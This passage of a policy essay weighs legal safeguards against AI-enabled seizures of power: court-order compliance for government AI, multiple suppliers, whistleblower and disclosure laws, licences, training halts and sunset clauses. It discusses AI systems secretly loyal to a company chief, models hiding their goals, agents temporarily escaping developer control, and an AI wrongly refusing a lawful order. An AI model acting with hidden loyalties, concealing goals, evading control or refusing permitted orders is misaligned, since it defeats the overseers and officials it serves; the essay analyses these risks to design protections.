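The designers of government AI could avoid much of this dispute by separating general views about the law from judgments in particular cases. Abraham Lincoln accepted that *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which denied that Black Americans could be citizens, bound the parties, but he refused to treat it as a rule for future policy. Similarly, a benefits agency's AI could generally use the government's interpretation of disability law, but if a judge ordered it to restart one woman's payments, it would have to do so unless a higher court suspended the order.

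Congress might have to impose this rule on an unwilling president. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether that would unconstitutionally intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. A president could also argue that the court had no jurisdiction, so the rule should require AI to obey the court's order while the government appeals.

### How the rule could be abused

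If every government AI system followed the latest court ruling, one judge could change how all of them behaved. People who wanted to control the government would have a strong reason to bribe, threaten or choose that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three randomly chosen district judges from around the country should hear these disputes first. Forged orders are another danger, so the systems would need a secure way to check that an order came from a court.

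A bigger problem is that oppressive laws can be valid. Viktor Orbán entrenched his party in Hungary largely through laws that parliament had properly passed. Law-following AI would have carried out those laws, perhaps more diligently than human officials who disliked them. It is therefore a much weaker restraint on leaders who control the legislature than on leaders who break the law.

AI could also apply ordinary laws too strictly. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars in Cambridge. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators may pass broad rules because they expect officials to use them sparingly. In practice, whoever writes the tests decides, for many laws, whether AI must never break them or has room for judgment, so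 the government should publish the tests and let outsiders challenge them.

### Remedies for a wrong refusal

Suppose a commander gives a lawful order to fire at an enemy position and the AI system refuses. According to the workshop proceedings, this kind of error could endanger the troops relying on the weapon, and an appeal to a judge would take far too long. The simplest remedy is to let a human carry out the order and take personal responsibility for it. Investigators could later use the system's records to decide whether the AI or the commander was wrong. An unlawful order would still need a human to carry it out, and that person could refuse, talk to a journalist or go to prison.

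This remedy requires the army to keep enough trained people to act without the AI. It would not help in combat too fast for humans, where a wrong refusal might cause deaths. That is a reason to have a short, clear list of acts that AI must refuse.

A citizen needs different remedies. If an AI system misinterprets the law and denies someone a benefit, that person should receive notice, reasons, a prompt decision from a human official and a right to go to court. If the AI carries out an unlawful order, the victim needs someone to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people claim damages from the federal government when its lawless AI harms them, and remove the immunities that normally block such claims. Courts could also cancel decisions made by such systems. The prisoner who lost their sight would then have a remedy if the preventive rule failed.

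### Several suppliers

Law-following AI could still have a hidden loyalty that the tests missed. Buying from several companies would limit the damage. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though it did so to get the best technology, not to prevent a coup.

Suppose each supplier has an independent 10 percent chance of selling AI that is secretly loyal to its chief executive. A government that buys from one supplier has a 10 percent chance of getting an entirely disloyal AI workforce. If it buys equally from three, the chance that all of them are disloyal falls to 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 27 percent. Using three suppliers therefore helps only if a disloyal third of the systems could not seize power alone, perhaps because the others would detect and resist them.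 The government should also mix suppliers within important units so that, for example, no company provides all the AI for the capital's police. The risks may not be independent, since an intruder might compromise several companies at once.

Having several suppliers offers little protection against a head of state who commands all the systems, and it can weaken each supplier's ability to say no. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon could turn to its competitors. If the law required every supplier's AI to refuse the same unlawful orders, a president could not escape the limits by changing supplier. Congress could also approve each system for particular uses, an idea that O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter raise, but its members would need technical help to judge the systems.

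This safeguard costs money, and more companies would hold military secrets. But it takes nothing from citizens and creates no regulator, and a legislature can easily change it.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Legislators and auditors can't test for a danger they don't know about. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans since January 2026. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The act covers catastrophes that seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

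New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in 2027, according to Fox News. Illinois has since enacted a law too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. These state laws may not survive federal opposition. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, although legal experts thought it rested on a flimsy reading of the Constitution, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025).

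SB 53 also makes companies assess the risks of models they use internally and report those risks to the state. This matters for lock-in, because a chief executive could use a powerful model to seize power without releasing it. But companies write these reports themselves, and the law keeps them confidential. A company planning a coup would not describe it in a report, so the safeguard depends on employees willing to disclose the plan.

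The protection for those employees is narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. SB 53 covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovered a hidden loyalty while working on something else might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that break no law.

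The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect people who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. Employees could not waive this protection by contract. In 2024 OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign broad promises not to criticise it by threatening to take away their shares, though it apologised and said it would not enforce the promises. The Institute for Law & AI supports the bill partly because companies would only have to refrain from retaliating. The bill would not protect people who went to the press, which is a serious limit if the government is part of the plot.

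Both camps have good reasons to support disclosure. It gives victims evidence they can use in court, and it can warn the public of a danger before it harms anyone. It restricts companies very little and gives officials no power to stop anyone from working.

### Reviews and licences

A government review before release is more intrusive, and its value depends on whether the release can be reversed. A company that discovers its chatbot is helping hackers can withdraw it, though the damage already done may be serious, but no company can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Advance review is therefore easiest to justify for downloadable models. The current US framework reportedly exempts these models if they are American.

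A review before release also does little to prevent a coup that uses unreleased models. The best evidence for such reviews concerns hacking and weapons, so advocates should defend them on those grounds instead of presenting them as protection against lock-in.

State laws do not yet set a safety standard that a model must meet before release. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new California laws that create approved auditors and a register of auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited. On November 18, 2026, state officials recommended that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

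These powers might be worth having, but an official who can shut down a model can also threaten a company that criticises the governor. A reviewable licence would need at least the following:

- A statute names the dangers that justify refusal and defines which models need a licence.
- The agency publishes its tests, or shows secret ones to lawyers with security clearance who represent the developer.
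- It decides within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and must persuade a judge if it needs longer.
- It gives written reasons for a refusal and says what the developer could change.
- A court hears any appeal within weeks, while the model stays unreleased.
- An emergency shutdown ends after a few days unless a judge extends it.
- The agency's powers expire unless the legislature renews them.

A ballot measure proposed in California in 2026 contained some of these features. It would have created a commission with seven appointed members, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). Companies would notify the commission before expanding their AI's capabilities. California's Legislative Analyst's Office says the commission could delay an expansion only in limited circumstances and subject to deadlines, though it could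 also issue emergency orders.

A commission is harder for one person to control than a single regulator, especially if different officials appoint its members. At the federal level this protection may be weak, because the Supreme Court increasingly favours presidential control of agencies. Judges may also defer to claims about national security, as two did when they upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. A well-designed licence is better than the informal system the United States has now, but disclosure and outside audits should come first where they would work almost as well.

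### A halt to frontier training

A halt is most justified if training a more capable model could itself lead to permanent loss of human control. People who accept that this is possible still disagree about whether training the next model could cause such a loss. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed that developers can temporarily lose control of a system, but not that anyone would be unable to regain it.

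A state could also try narrower measures, such as requiring human supervision of AI research while leaving companies free to train models for medicine. California's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement might require such supervision. Advocates of a halt can reply that nobody knows which improvements are safe, so a narrow rule might miss the dangerous one. This objection is serious, and better evidence about how quickly AI can improve itself could make it decisive.

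A halt meant to last until AI is proven safe would be hard to end, because researchers may never agree on a proof. A better law would specify which test results would end the halt and who would check them. The halt would also need to bind governments, or the army could gain sole control of the most capable AI. For these reasons the halt does worst on the six questions, even though it could prevent more harm than any of the other safeguards if the worst fears about AI are right.

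### Who has to prove what

Two people could accept all six questions and still disagree about the answers. Rights advocates generally say that anyone who wants to restrict a freedom must justify the restriction, because officials can always imagine a danger. Catastrophic-risk advocates would rather make developers prove that their models are safe, as drug companies must do for their drugs.

The burden of proof should depend on whom the safeguard restrains. A government has no right to run its police with AI, so it should have to prove to the legislature that its systems will comply with court orders. When a government wants to restrict a private developer, it should first show a credible route to serious harm. It could then require the developer to hand over the relevant test results, which it can't obtain otherwise. Requiring the developer to prove that no catastrophe is possible would amount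 to a ban.

### Evidence about an event that has never happened

Rights advocates, with wartime internment and the phone-records programme in mind, want evidence of actual or imminent harm. Catastrophic-risk advocates reply that such evidence would come too late to prevent lock-in.

Investigators can gather evidence about the parts of an event, such as a coup, before it happens. They can test whether a model hides its goals, whether it obeys an unlawful order, and how many human officials an agency could do without. If all the parts worked in realistic tests, it would be reckless to wait for an actual coup before adopting safeguards. If an essential part kept failing, the government should relax the restrictions that part was used to justify.

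The more a safeguard costs, the more of this evidence it needs. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a whistleblower law costing $10 million a year would have to cut the yearly risk by 1 in 100,000 to be worthwhile. A halt costing $500 billion a year would have to cut it by 50 percentage points. Catastrophic-risk advocates would object that a permanent dictatorship is far worse than a trillion-dollar loss. If they valued it at $1,000 trillion, the halt would need to cut the risk by only 1 in 2,000. These figures are invented, and rights advocates would rightly add that a total doesn't show who bears the cost. But they show why people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about a halt if they value the future differently. Hardly anyone would need to settle that disagreement before protecting whistleblowers, because the law costs so little that even a tiny cut in risk would justify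 it.

### Whether temporary powers end

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Rights advocates have reason to doubt that this is enough to keep a law temporary. In November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the act until a permanent law took over more than 26 years later. In the United States, 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire in 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

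Some laws with sunset clauses do expire. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to justify collecting phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020 after several extensions. The federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended on schedule in 2004. That example worries people who want to prevent catastrophic risks, because the ban's supporters thought the danger remained. A law against dangerous AI could likewise lapse because legislators were busy or companies had lobbied them, just as the technology became more capable.

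A sunset clause is more likely to matter if the law specifies in advance what evidence would justify renewal and requires someone outside the agency to report on that evidence. Legislators should also have to vote on each power separately, so that they cannot renew an unpopular one by attaching it to a popular one.

Not every safeguard should expire, however. Powers to inspect data centres, shut systems down or stop companies from releasing models should end unless the legislature renews them, since officials could otherwise keep using them after the reason for them had gone. Rules that restrain the government should normally stay in force until the legislature repeals them. If a law requiring police AI to obey court orders expired automatically, a president who wanted the AI to obey him instead would only have to persuade one house of Congress not to renew the law.
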